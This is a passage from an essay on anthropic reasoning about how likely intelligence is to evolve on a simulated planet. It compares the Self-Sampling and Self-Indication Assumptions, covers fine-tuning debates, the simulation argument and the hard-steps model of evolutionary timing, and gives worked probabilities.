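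The likelihood 1 − (1 − p)^N is the probability that at least one of N planets produces intelligence. But we also know that this particular planet did, and the probability of that is p, whatever the value of N. If this more specific fact is the right evidence to use, the size of the universe doesn't matter. Our existence then favours p = 1% over p = one in a million by 10,000 to 1, even with 100 million planets. The harmonic-number formula then applies with N = 1, which raises the chance of success for one simulated planet from 6% to 50%.

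Philosophers have mostly debated this choice in connection with fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life would be impossible if certain physical constants had been slightly different. Some take fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse, a large collection of universes with different constants. In 1987 Ian Hacking argued that one version of this inference commits what he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler commits this fallacy if he walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six and concludes that there must have been many earlier rolls. He is mistaken because earlier rolls don't affect this one.

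In a reply, P. J. McGrath described a person who goes to sleep and will be woken only if somebody rolls a double six. On waking, this person has evidence that there were many rolls. McGrath thought our position was like the sleeper's, since we could not have observed a universe without life.

White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, changed the story again so that each of several sleepers has a partner who rolls the dice once, and each sleeper wakes only if their own partner gets a double six. A sleeper who wakes learns that their partner rolled a double six, but learns nothing about how many other partners there are. White argued that we should not replace specific evidence with something vaguer. For example, if he feels sick, he can't use the vaguer fact that someone in the room feels sick as evidence that a man called Adam got drunk last night.

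Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, defends White with a case in which the person drawing the inference does not exist before the dice are rolled. Jane learns that her mother's fertility doctor had decided to fertilise the egg only if the dice came up double six. Jane would be wrong to infer that many other doctors had done the same.

Bradley replies that the strength of the evidence depends on how it was selected. He describes an urn that is equally likely to contain one ball or two, each of which is equally likely to be big or small. If only small balls can pass through the hole, a small ball comes out with probability 1/2 when the urn has one ball and 3/4 when it has two, so seeing a small ball is evidence that the urn has two. If balls of either size can pass, the ball that comes out is small with probability 1/2 in both cases, so its size is not evidence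 for either number. Bradley thinks observers are like people watching the small hole, because they can see only universes that permit life.

He also answers those who think we could have existed only in this particular universe. Suppose a million people are each paired with a possible roll, and only those whose rolls take place are brought to the laboratory. Anyone who is brought there then has evidence that many rolls took place.

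These cases were designed to test inferences about the number of rolls. If we suppose that the dice may be loaded, so that the probability of a double six is unknown, the cases can also show what we can infer about p from our existence. The last column of the table adds this question to the published cases.

| Case | Probability of the observation | Evidence for many rolls? | Evidence that double sixes are likely? |
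|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: walking in on one roll | p | No | Yes |
| McGrath: waking if anyone succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^N | Yes | Very little if N is large |
| White: waking if one's partner succeeds | p | No | Yes |
| Bradley: a million possible sleepers | p × N/1,000,000 | Yes | Yes |

White's position therefore weakens the case for a multiverse but strengthens the case for expecting intelligence in a fresh run. McGrath's position has the opposite effect. Bradley's last case supports both a large universe and a high p.

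The philosophical debate remains unresolved. *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning* (2008) agrees with White that the data should be about this universe, even if we can't say which of the many universes it is. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) adds that the multiverse inference works only if any universe with the same properties as ours counts as ours. By contrast, *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) accepts that Hacking identified a real fallacy but denies that arguments for many universes commit it. Friederich suggests that established standards of rationality may be unable to settle the matter.

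Some critics of White say that our universe could not have had different constants and still been the same universe. Goff argues that this reply is unavailable in the leading scientific version of the multiverse. The question is easier for planets, because Earth could clearly have remained lifeless and still been Earth.

The harder question is whether it matters that we picked out "this planet" only after intelligence had evolved on it. Suppose that p is one in a million and there are 100 million suitable planets. About 100 of them will produce intelligence, and if the inhabitants of each reason from the success of "this planet", all of them will wrongly favour a high p. A defender of this reasoning can reply that if p were 1%, a million civilisations would use it and be right. The Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption differ mainly over whether those extra observers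 should count. The first gives McGrath's likelihood in the simplest case, while the second gives a likelihood proportional to N × p.

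## Choosing a rule for reasoning from one's own existence

Two rules for treating one's own existence as evidence dominate the debate, and they give very different answers about p. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people reason as if they were drawn at random from the observers that actually exist in some set, called their reference class. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they also favour each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers who would be in their situation if it were true. Some authors use "SIA" for the extra principle alone, but here it means the two combined.

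### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss to compare the rules. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a separate numbered room and can't see or contact anyone else. They all know the set-up, but at first they don't know their room numbers.

Under SSA, someone who has just woken should think heads and tails equally likely. Everyone in the reference class wakes in a room either way, so waking in one is no evidence about the coin. Suppose they then learn that their room is one of the first ten. That was certain if the coin landed heads and had a probability of only 1% if it landed tails. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

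Under SIA, the person should favour tails by 100 to 1 on waking, because tails would put 100 times as many people in that situation. Learning that the room is one of the first ten brings the odds back to even, because ten people would learn this whichever way the coin landed.

| Rule | Probability of heads on waking | Probability of heads after learning that the room is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
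| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

The SSA result depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who know that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 50%. The SIA result doesn't depend on the class, as the equations in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) show. SIA multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the total number of observers, and the likelihood of the evidence is the share of those observers who have it. The total cancels, leaving the number of observers with that evidence, which is ten for both tails (1,000 × 10/1,000) and heads (10 × 10/10).

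*What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides by Shulman, illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 numbers if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call has good reason to favour tails by 100 to 1. SIA extends this reasoning to existence. Critics can object that people the show doesn't call still exist and can notice that they weren't called, whereas people God doesn't create never exist to notice anything.

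### What the rules imply about p

For the evolution of intelligence, a natural reference class under SSA is evolved observers, or all intelligent beings produced by evolution. SSA then gives the familiar likelihood 1 − (1 − p)^N, so in a large enough universe our existence doesn't change the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence.

Under SIA, the odds shift towards Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because that scenario has about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if everything else we knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. SIA therefore restores the naive inference that the selection objection had blocked.

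The table shows the size of this effect for less extreme hypotheses. It compares the earlier estimates for a one-planet simulation, which used SSA's likelihood, with those from SIA. Both columns use Balbi and Lingam's three priors, with a cutoff at 10^-15, and assume 10^7 suitable planets in the real universe.

| Prior | Chance under SSA | Chance under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (uniform) | 50% | 67% |
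| Agnostic (log-uniform) | 6% | 50% |
| Pessimistic (proportional to 1/p²) | 1 in 11 million | 3% |

When N is known, the likelihood under SIA is proportional to p, so updating turns the pessimist's prior into the agnostic's and the agnostic's into the optimist's. Everyone becomes more hopeful, but the pessimist still expects a one-planet simulation to fail.

The result also depends on how many uncertain steps p is divided into. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) splits p into the chance that life begins on a planet and the chance that life then leads to conscious observers, and gives each a log-uniform prior. With a likelihood proportional to the product of the two chances, each becomes uniformly distributed between almost 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. A single simulated planet then has a 25% chance of producing observers, compared with 50% when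 the agnostic treats p as one unknown. Each further step with the same kind of uncertainty halves the figure again, so ten steps in total bring it to about 1 in 1,000. SIA gives much stronger grounds for rejecting values like 10^-1000 than for expecting observers on any one planet.

### Late arrival and an empty sky

SIA favours hypotheses with many observers who share our evidence, which includes when we arrived and what we see. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. Shulman and Bostrom note that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations in total but fewer that arrived as late as ours. Beyond a certain point, therefore, the more easily intelligence evolves, the fewer observers there are in our position.

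The sky also shows no sign of other civilisations. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, combined this fact with SIA in a model where some civilisations spread in every direction at a constant speed v and take over each galaxy they reach. If such civilisations arose too often, one would have taken over our galaxy before humans evolved. Olson therefore weighted each possible rate of appearance by the rate itself, as SIA requires, multiplied by the fraction of space that would still be empty today. Starting from a log-uniform prior, Olson found a probability of 1 − (v/c)³, where c is the speed of light, that at least one expanding civilisation is visible from Earth. This is 87.5% if they expand at half the speed of light.

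His formulas can also give a rough value for p. For expansion at half the speed of light, the average rate is about 0.006 expanding civilisations per cubic billion light years per billion years. Over ten billion years, with 10^22 stars in the observable universe, that is about one for every 4 × 10^17 stars. If every species like ours went on to expand, p would be tiny and a simulation of one planet would almost certainly fail, even under SIA.

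The solution is to suppose that few species expand. Olson and Ord use q for the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand, and v for their top speed. With a sufficiently broad log-uniform prior for how often such civilisations appear, SIA divides the prior for q by q and the prior for v by v³. A q of 1% gains a factor of 100 over a q of 100%, and a top speed of 0.1c gains a factor of 729 over one of 0.9c, because rarer or slower expansion leaves more empty space in which species like ours can evolve. Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion without equations. They argue that if we initially give even 0.1% credence to some barrier that stops civilisations after they arise, such as the impossibility of interstellar travel, SIA will favour that barrier over the view that intelligence is extremely rare.

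SIA is therefore compatible with a high p only if most civilisations die out, stay at home or travel very slowly. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) calls the clash between SIA and the silent sky a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if they should be common. It concludes that supporters of SIA need a mechanism that suppresses observers, and counts this as tacit support for its own proposal, a destructive "infection". That support is weak, because it relies on only the silent sky and a disputed rule.

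None of this makes Hard Intelligence plausible again, because one civilisation for every 4 × 10^17 stars is still far more than one for every 10^1000 living planets. The late arrival of intelligence on Earth and the lack of visible alien civilisations matter mainly to someone simulating a few planets, for whom a p of one in a billion is almost as bad as zero.

### The reference class and the doomsday argument

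The main difficulty for SSA is that there is no agreed way to choose the reference class, and the choice can decide the answer. Suppose there are a million planets with animals, and that intelligence evolves either on 1 in 100 of them or on 1 in 10,000. If the reference class contains only intelligent observers, our existence barely favours either hypothesis, since both almost guarantee that such observers exist. If the class instead includes every animal with a nervous system, intelligent beings make up about 100 times as large a share of it under the first hypothesis, so our being intelligent favours that hypothesis by about 100 to 1. Between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, the wider class restores a factor of roughly 10^1000. Someone using SSA can therefore block or restore the naive inference by choosing whether the class includes animals such as worms.

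Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference class problem is only apparent. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and doesn't know the population of any country. If she starts with a uniform prior for the Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales is the larger of the two from 1/2 to 3/4. If she instead treats herself as drawn from the United Kingdom and North America, her evidence also bears on other shares, such as the Welsh share of the United Kingdom, but her conclusion about Wales and the United States stays the same. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of class is harmless as long as the class is at least as large as the population in question.

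When they consider the abundance of life, they choose conscious observers as the class and get the likelihood 1 − (1 − p)^N. They add that a different class would be unlikely to change the result. But their own condition seems to count against this choice when the question is how often life leads to intelligence. That question is about all living planets, including those with nothing more intelligent than a worm, and a class that covers those planets gives the 100-to-1 ratio above. A defender could reply that nobody could have found themselves to be a worm, since worms don't wonder what they are. This is a reasonable argument for leaving worms out, but it relies on a view about observers rather than on probability theory.

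SSA also leads to the doomsday argument, a controversial case for expecting humanity to end soon. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, explains it with two urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. If someone draws a ball from one of them and it is number 7, the probability that the urn holds ten balls is 0.99999. The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to people, numbered in order of birth. Someone alive today is roughly the sixty-billionth human. There might be 100 billion humans in total if humanity dies out early, and 10^18 if it spreads through the galaxy. Treating oneself as a random human makes a birth rank of sixty billion 10 million times more likely if humanity dies out early than if it spreads through the galaxy.

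SIA avoids this conclusion because it gives the larger population a boost of exactly 10 million before anyone considers birth rank. Supporters of SIA, such as the physicist Ken Olum, see this as a strong point in its favour. According to Ćirković, Olum thinks the chance of an event, such as an asteroid strike, should not depend on its consequences.

A case from Bostrom, retold by Ćirković, shows what can happen if it does. An all-powerful world government expects a series of dangerous gamma-ray bursts and resolves that, for each burst that happens, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans many times over. Under SSA, such a large future population would make the citizens' early position extremely unusual, so they should now expect the bursts not to happen.

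Ćirković defends SSA against this objection. He says that no paradox arises, because nobody could use the supposed influence of the future to prevent its own cause, and that the probabilities in question express ignorance rather than physical chances. These points show that the case is consistent, but the government would still have a reason to feel safe from gamma-ray bursts because of a resolution about colonies. That seems like a lot to accept in order to keep SSA unmodified.

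### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA has its own awkward case, also due to Bostrom. Physicists have narrowed their theories down to two, which are equally supported by everything else they know. On one theory the universe contains a trillion observers, and on the other it contains a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to perform a decisive experiment when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already favours the larger universe by a trillion trillion to one. If the experiment points to the smaller universe, the philosopher will dismiss the result unless the evidence is stronger than those odds.

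The presumptuous philosopher problem also arises in biology. Under SIA, the starting factor of 10^1000 against Hard Intelligence is too large for anything we could plausibly learn about cells or brains to overcome. Shulman calls SIA "almost an a priori argument" for the easy evolution of intelligence, since its likelihood ratios overwhelm most priors almost regardless of the data.

Defenders of SIA have several replies. One is that the philosopher's confidence will usually be justified. If we imagine many universes of each size, nearly all the observers live in the large ones, so nearly everyone who follows the philosopher's advice will be right. Critics can answer that only one of the two universes is real, so the observers in the other shouldn't count.

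Another reply is that SSA also leads to presumptuous conclusions. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument will give odds of 10 million to 1 against a galactic future for humanity without studying any of the dangers humanity faces. This makes SIA look less peculiar, but it doesn't make the philosopher's confidence easier to accept.

Olson and Ord reply that SIA can be tested. In their model it strongly favours a low top speed for spacecraft, which they regard as a near-term prediction about technology. They mention Breakthrough Starshot, a project that aims to send a small craft to another star at a fifth of the speed of light. If much faster travel proved practical, that would count against either SIA or their assumptions about how civilisations expand, but it would not show which was wrong.

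Ćirković thinks SIA may already have failed a test. In an accelerating universe, nothing beyond a certain distance can ever affect us. If we count only observers who can affect us, SIA favours a universe without this limit, because it would contain more of them. Astronomers have had good evidence since 1998 that the limit exists. The objection has little force against supporters of SIA who count all observers, however distant.

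Infinite populations are harder for SIA to handle. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if someone gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises that probability to 1. In an online discussion of their paper, one commenter blamed careless priors about infinity rather than SIA. But some cosmologists have serious reasons for considering an infinite universe, so it would be odd to give it a probability of exactly zero.

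An infinite universe also weakens the case for a high p. If there are infinitely many suitable planets, even a p of 10^-1000 yields infinitely many intelligent species, so counting them can't favour one value over another. Olson and Ord count observers per unit of volume instead, which restores the preference for a high p. This is a sensible way to compare the hypotheses, but it is an addition to SIA and needs its own justification.

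### Conditioning on everything one remembers

The statistician Radford Neal tried to avoid both rules. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he proposed that people should use all the evidence they have, including their most trivial memories. The evidence takes the form "someone with exactly these memories exists", without specifying which person one is. It is "non-indexical" because it leaves out indexicals, which are words such as "I" or "here" whose reference depends on who uses them.

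Suppose that wherever intelligence evolves, there is an extremely small chance ε that someone has exactly Alice's memories. The probability that such a person exists anywhere is 1 − (1 − pε)^N. Because ε is so small, this is very nearly N × p × ε, and ε cancels when we compare hypotheses. The method therefore gives the same answer as SIA without a reference class or any special principle about existence.

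It also has the same drawbacks. Brewer and colleagues, who were inspired by Neal but came to disagree with him, show that her existence alone could make Alice 99.9% sure that life begins on more than 1 planet in 1,000. They consider this another form of the presumptuous philosopher's mistake.

In an enormous universe, the method gives a different answer from SIA. Once N is so large that someone is certain to have Alice's memories, the likelihood is 1 for every value of p, and her existence no longer favours easy evolution. The answer to a biological question would then depend on whether the universe contains duplicates of her.

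*Anthropics*, an online post, objects that the method is inconsistent over time, because people using it can expect their probabilities to change in a known direction. Suppose there is either one copy of Alice or 100, with equal probability, and each copy will soon see a random number between one and a million. At first the odds are even, because someone is certain to have her memories either way. But whatever number she sees, some copy was about 100 times likelier to see it if there are 100 copies. She therefore knows in advance that she will favour 100 copies by about 100 to 1, yet under this method her odds must stay even until she sees the number. Under SIA she would favour 100 copies from the start.

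Brewer and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call Full Indexical Conditioning. They multiply the probability that Alice exists by the probability that she is selected from all existing observers. If there are M_obs observers, the probability that one of them is Alice is ε × M_obs, and the probability of selecting her is 1/M_obs. The product is ε as long as anyone exists, so their likelihood for p depends only on the chance that there is at least one observer. It therefore matches the likelihood under SSA with evolved observers as the reference class.

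They compare the method to running a simulation in which beings may or may not arise. If none do, the program reports that there were none. If some do, it picks one at random and returns that being's details. A crowded universe and a nearly empty one would each return one being's details, so receiving them gives almost no evidence about how crowded the universe is.

The analogy is helpful, but it settles the dispute by having the program return one report per universe. If the program instead returned the details of every being in every run, most reports would come from crowded universes, and someone who read one at random would have reason to favour a high p, as SIA requires. Supporters of SSA and SIA disagree about whether our own position resembles one report per universe or one report per being.

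### Betting on a simulation

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, suggests asking what policy people in such situations should adopt, rather than what they should believe. His theory uses ordinary probabilities, calculated as if by someone outside all the possible worlds. It then takes into account that people who reason in the same way will make the same choice.

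A bet on a simulation shows how this works. Suppose that a universe has a million suitable planets. Intelligence arises on 1,000 of them if evolution is easy and on exactly one if it is hard. An outsider would think the two hypotheses equally likely. Each civilisation is about to run a simulation of 10,000 planets, which will almost certainly produce intelligence if evolution is easy and almost certainly won't if it is hard. A machine offers to sell every civilisation a coupon that pays £1 if its simulation succeeds. The civilisations reason in the same way, so either all of them buy at a given price or none do.

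Let the price be £x. If evolution is easy, 1,000 civilisations each gain £(1 − x), and if it is hard, a single civilisation loses £x. If they want to maximise the total winnings of all civilisations, they should buy whenever 1,000 × (1 − x) is greater than x, which means at any price below about 99.9 pence. If they want to maximise the average winnings per civilisation, the gain is £(1 − x) however many civilisations share in it, so they should pay no more than 50 pence.

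These prices match the probabilities under SIA and SSA, but the buyers agree on all the facts and differ only in what they want. Armstrong's own example is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and doesn't remember the earlier waking. A coupon that pays £1 on tails is worth £2/3 to her if she adds up the winnings from both wakings, and £1/2 if she averages them.

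Armstrong deals with the presumptuous philosopher in the same way. A philosopher who cares only about himself should bet on the larger universe at even odds. One who cares about everyone's total welfare should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers like him will win the same bet. He can accept those odds without being extremely confident that the universe is the larger one.

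This theory also replaces the arbitrary choice of reference class, or whom to count as an observer, with a choice of whose welfare to include in an average. That choice can legitimately depend on one's values. If Sleeping Beauty averages her winnings over a large population of bystanders as well as her own wakings, the price she should pay rises from £1/2 towards £2/3. Armstrong finds that a selfish person may follow either set of odds, depending on whether she counts as herself a psychologically identical person who might have existed in her place.

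Adlam's argument in *Against Self-Location* (2024) fits well with this approach. She argues that no rule for assigning purely self-locating probabilities is rationally compelling. These probabilities concern only where or who one is in a world whose contents are already known. In practical decisions, she says, they encode the goals of the person using them. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* likewise recommends thinking of oneself as the collection of all one's copies and using ordinary, non-anthropic priors.

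Armstrong's theory works well for bets, but a scientist who asks whether a simulation will succeed may want a probability rather than a purchase price. The theory provides only the outsider's probability, 50% in the example, and no rule for adjusting it. Since no argument has settled the choice between SSA and SIA, it is safest to calculate with both and rely only on conclusions that hold under each. The agnostic's chance of success on one simulated planet is 50% under SIA and 6% under SSA, so our existence alone doesn't show that such a simulation will probably succeed.

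### If we live in a simulation ourselves

These calculations assume that Earth belongs to the basic physical world. Bostrom's simulation argument gives a reason to doubt this. As *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* restates it, at least one of three claims is true:

- Humanity will very probably die out before it becomes able to run detailed simulations of its own history.
- Civilisations with that ability almost never run many such simulations.
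- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument assumes that simulated people can be conscious. If advanced civilisations exist and run many simulations, simulated people will greatly outnumber everyone else, so anyone who can't tell whether they are simulated probably is. Bostrom doesn't conclude that we are in a simulation, because advanced civilisations may not exist or may not run many simulations. He has put the probability that we are in one at about 20%, and Chalmers at about 25%.

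SIA makes the argument much stronger. Suppose someone assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that simulators create a trillion simulated people like us for every physical one. Under SSA with a class of people like us, that probability stays the same. SIA multiplies the odds by about a trillion, which makes them about a million to one in favour of the hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom warn that SIA can turn a very small initial credence into near-certainty in this way.

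This also changes what SIA implies about p. If most observers like us are simulated, their number depends mainly on how much computing power the simulators control. Shulman and Bostrom note that more frequent evolution raises this number only until civilisations have claimed most of the available resources. After that, extra civilisations share the same resources and add few observers. SIA still rules out a p so small that most of the universe goes unused, but it no longer gives much reason to prefer a p of 1% over a p of 1 in a million.

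*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that civilisations will avoid running such simulations. A civilisation that might itself be simulated can't know how much computing power supports it. If it creates conscious beings who build simulations of their own, these could exhaust the computers that everything ultimately runs on, or alarm whoever runs them, and its own world could be shut down. This risk may well discourage many civilisations, but a few that ignored it could still create more people than all the others combined. Under SIA, even a slight chance of this could dominate the calculation.

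If we live in a simulation, the evidence our existence gives about simulated evolution depends on how the simulation began. If its creators started with a lifeless planet and never intervened, then evolution has produced intelligence in a simulation at least once. That would be more direct evidence than anything from a physical Earth. If they started with a population of humans and a ready-made fossil record, our existence would show nothing about whether evolution can produce intelligence.

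Simulators can add a second observation selection effect by choosing which runs to keep. Deleting a run after it has failed to produce observers makes no difference to what anyone sees, since nobody lived in it. But if simulators save money by deleting every run that has no nervous systems after four billion years, they also remove slow histories that might have produced intelligence later. Observers in the remaining runs will all find that nervous systems appeared within four billion years, even if evolution usually takes far longer to produce them.

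Adjusting the conditions could mislead the inhabitants even more. Suppose simulators start equal numbers of untouched runs, which produce intelligence 1 time in 1,000, and adjusted runs, which always produce it. If they keep every successful run, about 1,000 of every 1,001 surviving runs will be adjusted. Inhabitants who assumed their own history was typical of what their laws produce would badly overestimate how often untouched runs produce intelligence.

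Copying has a similar effect under SIA. If simulators copy one successful run a million times, the number of observers with that history rises a millionfold, though evolution succeeded only once. To estimate p, the inhabitants would need to know how many independent runs the simulators started, including those they deleted. They might find no evidence of that number inside a surviving run.

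## What the timing of evolution adds

All observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, but how early it evolved differs between planets. Suppose humans had appeared in the first 1% of Earth's habitable period. If intelligence usually evolves quickly, most observers would find a date that early. If it requires a single event so improbable that it never happens on most planets, only about 1% of observers would, because the event is equally likely to happen at any time in the period. The date can therefore help us tell the two hypotheses apart even under SSA, where our existence alone is almost no evidence if the universe is large.

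Humans appeared late in the time available for evolution. Earth's oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, expect the brightening Sun to end complex life 0.8 to 1.3 billion years from now, so roughly four-fifths of that time had passed before humans appeared.

### Carter's three timescales

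In 1983 Brandon Carter built an argument on this late arrival. He compared three lengths of time:

- the average time that evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if nothing cut it short, which nobody knows
- the time that it took on Earth, about 5 billion years
- the time available, which he took to be the Sun's stable lifetime of about 10 billion years

The second and third figures agree to within a factor of two. Carter assumed that they are not directly related, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars, so the match needs an explanation. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes how Carter worked through the possible values of the unknown first figure.

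If intelligence usually evolves in much less time than the Sun provides, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth, and Carter found it hard to think of any reason for a long delay. If it usually takes about as long as the Sun provides, two unrelated processes happen to take the same time, which he thought much less plausible. If it usually takes far longer, it won't evolve on most planets before their star dies. Where it does evolve, it will typically take a good part of the star's lifetime, as it did on Earth. Carter chose this last option and concluded that beings like us are rare.

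The argument's first step has a weak point, because Earth's surface may have had to change slowly before intelligence could evolve. That would be the kind of delay Carter couldn't think of.

### How the chance of success grows with time

Carter's conclusion implies at least one hard step, meaning a necessary step whose expected waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime. If a step has a constant chance of happening each year and an expected waiting time α, the probability that it happens within time t is 1 − e^(−t/α). When α is much longer than t, this probability is about t/α.

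Carter multiplied these probabilities together for n independent steps. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that the steps form a chain, in which each becomes possible only after the one before, so his figure is too high. For hard steps, the correction is to divide by n!, the number of orders in which n events can fall, because only one order counts:

chance of finishing n hard steps by time t ≈ t^n / (n! × α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

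Among the planets that finish within their habitable lifetime, T, the share that finish by time t is the chance of finishing by t divided by the chance of finishing by T. The n! and all the waiting times cancel, which leaves (t/T)^n. The difficulty of the steps therefore determines how many planets succeed but has almost no effect on when they do. Among the planets that succeed, a step with an expected wait of 100 billion years gives nearly the same distribution of finishing times as one with an expected wait of 10^100 years.

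On successful planets, the dates of the steps are distributed like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The average gap between consecutive steps is T/(n + 1), and so is the average gap between the last step and the end of habitability.

*The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) illustrates the effect with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each.

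| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The chance of opening all five in time is about 1 in 10,000. Someone who saw only the successes would think the last two locks were equally difficult, although one is ten times harder than the other. The two easy locks still take roughly their usual times.

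According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to explain when cancer appears, and it is now standard in medicine. Data have confirmed that cancer risk follows a power law in time, and researchers sometimes use the exponent to infer how many rare mutations a cancer needs.

For Earth, suppose that T is 5.5 billion years and that 1.1 billion of them remain. The last column of the table is (4.4/5.5)^n.

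| Hard steps (n) | Average time left on successful planets | Share that finish at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 billion years | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 billion years | 2 in 10 billion |

With seven hard steps, one successful planet in five would produce intelligence as early as Earth did, so the timing gives no reason to reject seven. It does give a strong reason to reject a hundred or more, because we would then expect much less time to be left. But the timing can't rule out a single step with a probability of 10^-1000, so Hard Intelligence could still be true if evolution required such a step.

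The best estimate of n depends on forecasts of Earth's future. Carter first proposed one or two hard steps because he thought life had another 5 billion years. After climate models shortened that to about 1 billion, he raised his estimate to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one study whose best fit is four and another that finds up to 12 compatible with the evidence. These forecasts are still changing, and Mills and colleagues give a range of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. At the upper end, the average-gap formula gives only two or three hard steps.

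### Longer runs and more planets

As long as the steps stay hard, doubling a simulated planet's habitable time multiplies its chance of producing intelligence by 2^n, where n is the number of hard steps. This is a factor of 16 for four steps and 128 for seven. Doubling the number of planets at most doubles the chance that intelligence evolves on at least one of them. If both changes take the same amount of computation, a simulator who faces several hard steps should run each planet for longer rather than add more planets.

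Suppose there are four steps, each with an expected wait of 100 billion years. A planet that stays habitable for 5.5 billion years has about a 4 in 10 million chance of completing all four. Over 11 billion years, the chance rises to about 6 in a million. Over a trillion years it is 99%, because the steps are no longer hard when the time available is ten times the expected wait for each.

Extra time helps much less if intelligence depended on one enormous stroke of luck, because n is then 1 and doubling the time only doubles the chance of success. It doesn't help at all with what *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* calls try-once steps, which succeed or fail for good at the first attempt. A planet's initial composition may be one such step. A simulator needs more planets to get past steps of this kind.

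The simulated star also has to last long enough. Red dwarfs, the smallest and dimmest ordinary stars, burn for about a trillion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, if their planets were as suitable as Earth, intelligence would be between 10,000 and 10 billion times more likely to arise on one of them than on a planet with Earth's lifespan. A typical observer would then orbit a red dwarf. Since we don't, they predict that something makes such planets at least 10,000 times less habitable than Earth. If they are right, simulating a red dwarf would not provide the extra time. The simulator would have to stop a star like the Sun from brightening, which means interfering with the laws the simulation was supposed to copy.

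### The early start of life

The date when life began is separate evidence from the date when intelligence appeared, and it is more encouraging. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* describes a 2002 argument that the faster life began on Earth, the more probable it is on other planets.

Selection weakens this argument. Suppose that evolution always takes 3.7 billion years to get from the first life to intelligence, and that Earth has 0.9 billion years left. Life then had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago, or nobody would be here to date it. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, uses this example to show why fossils 3.7 billion years old are not surprising even if life usually starts slowly. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.)

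Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, allowed for this selection effect and found that the answer depended mostly on the choice of prior. Life's early start is some evidence that life is common, but under plausible uninformative priors it is still consistent with an arbitrarily low probability of life arising. They thought that a single case of life with a separate origin would be much stronger evidence.

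Kipping reduced the dependence on priors by comparing two hypotheses, that life starts fast or slowly relative to Earth's habitable lifetime, rather than estimating how often life begins. He then calculated the lowest odds that the dates allow. His first version, *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), gave odds of at least 3 to 1 for a fast start. It also weakly favored, at 3 to 2, the view that intelligence rarely emerges.

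For dates like Earth's, the odds in favour of a fast start are at least T/(2t), where t is the time before the first evidence of life and T is the habitable lifetime, which he takes to be 5.3 billion years in his main calculation.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Minimum odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
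| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

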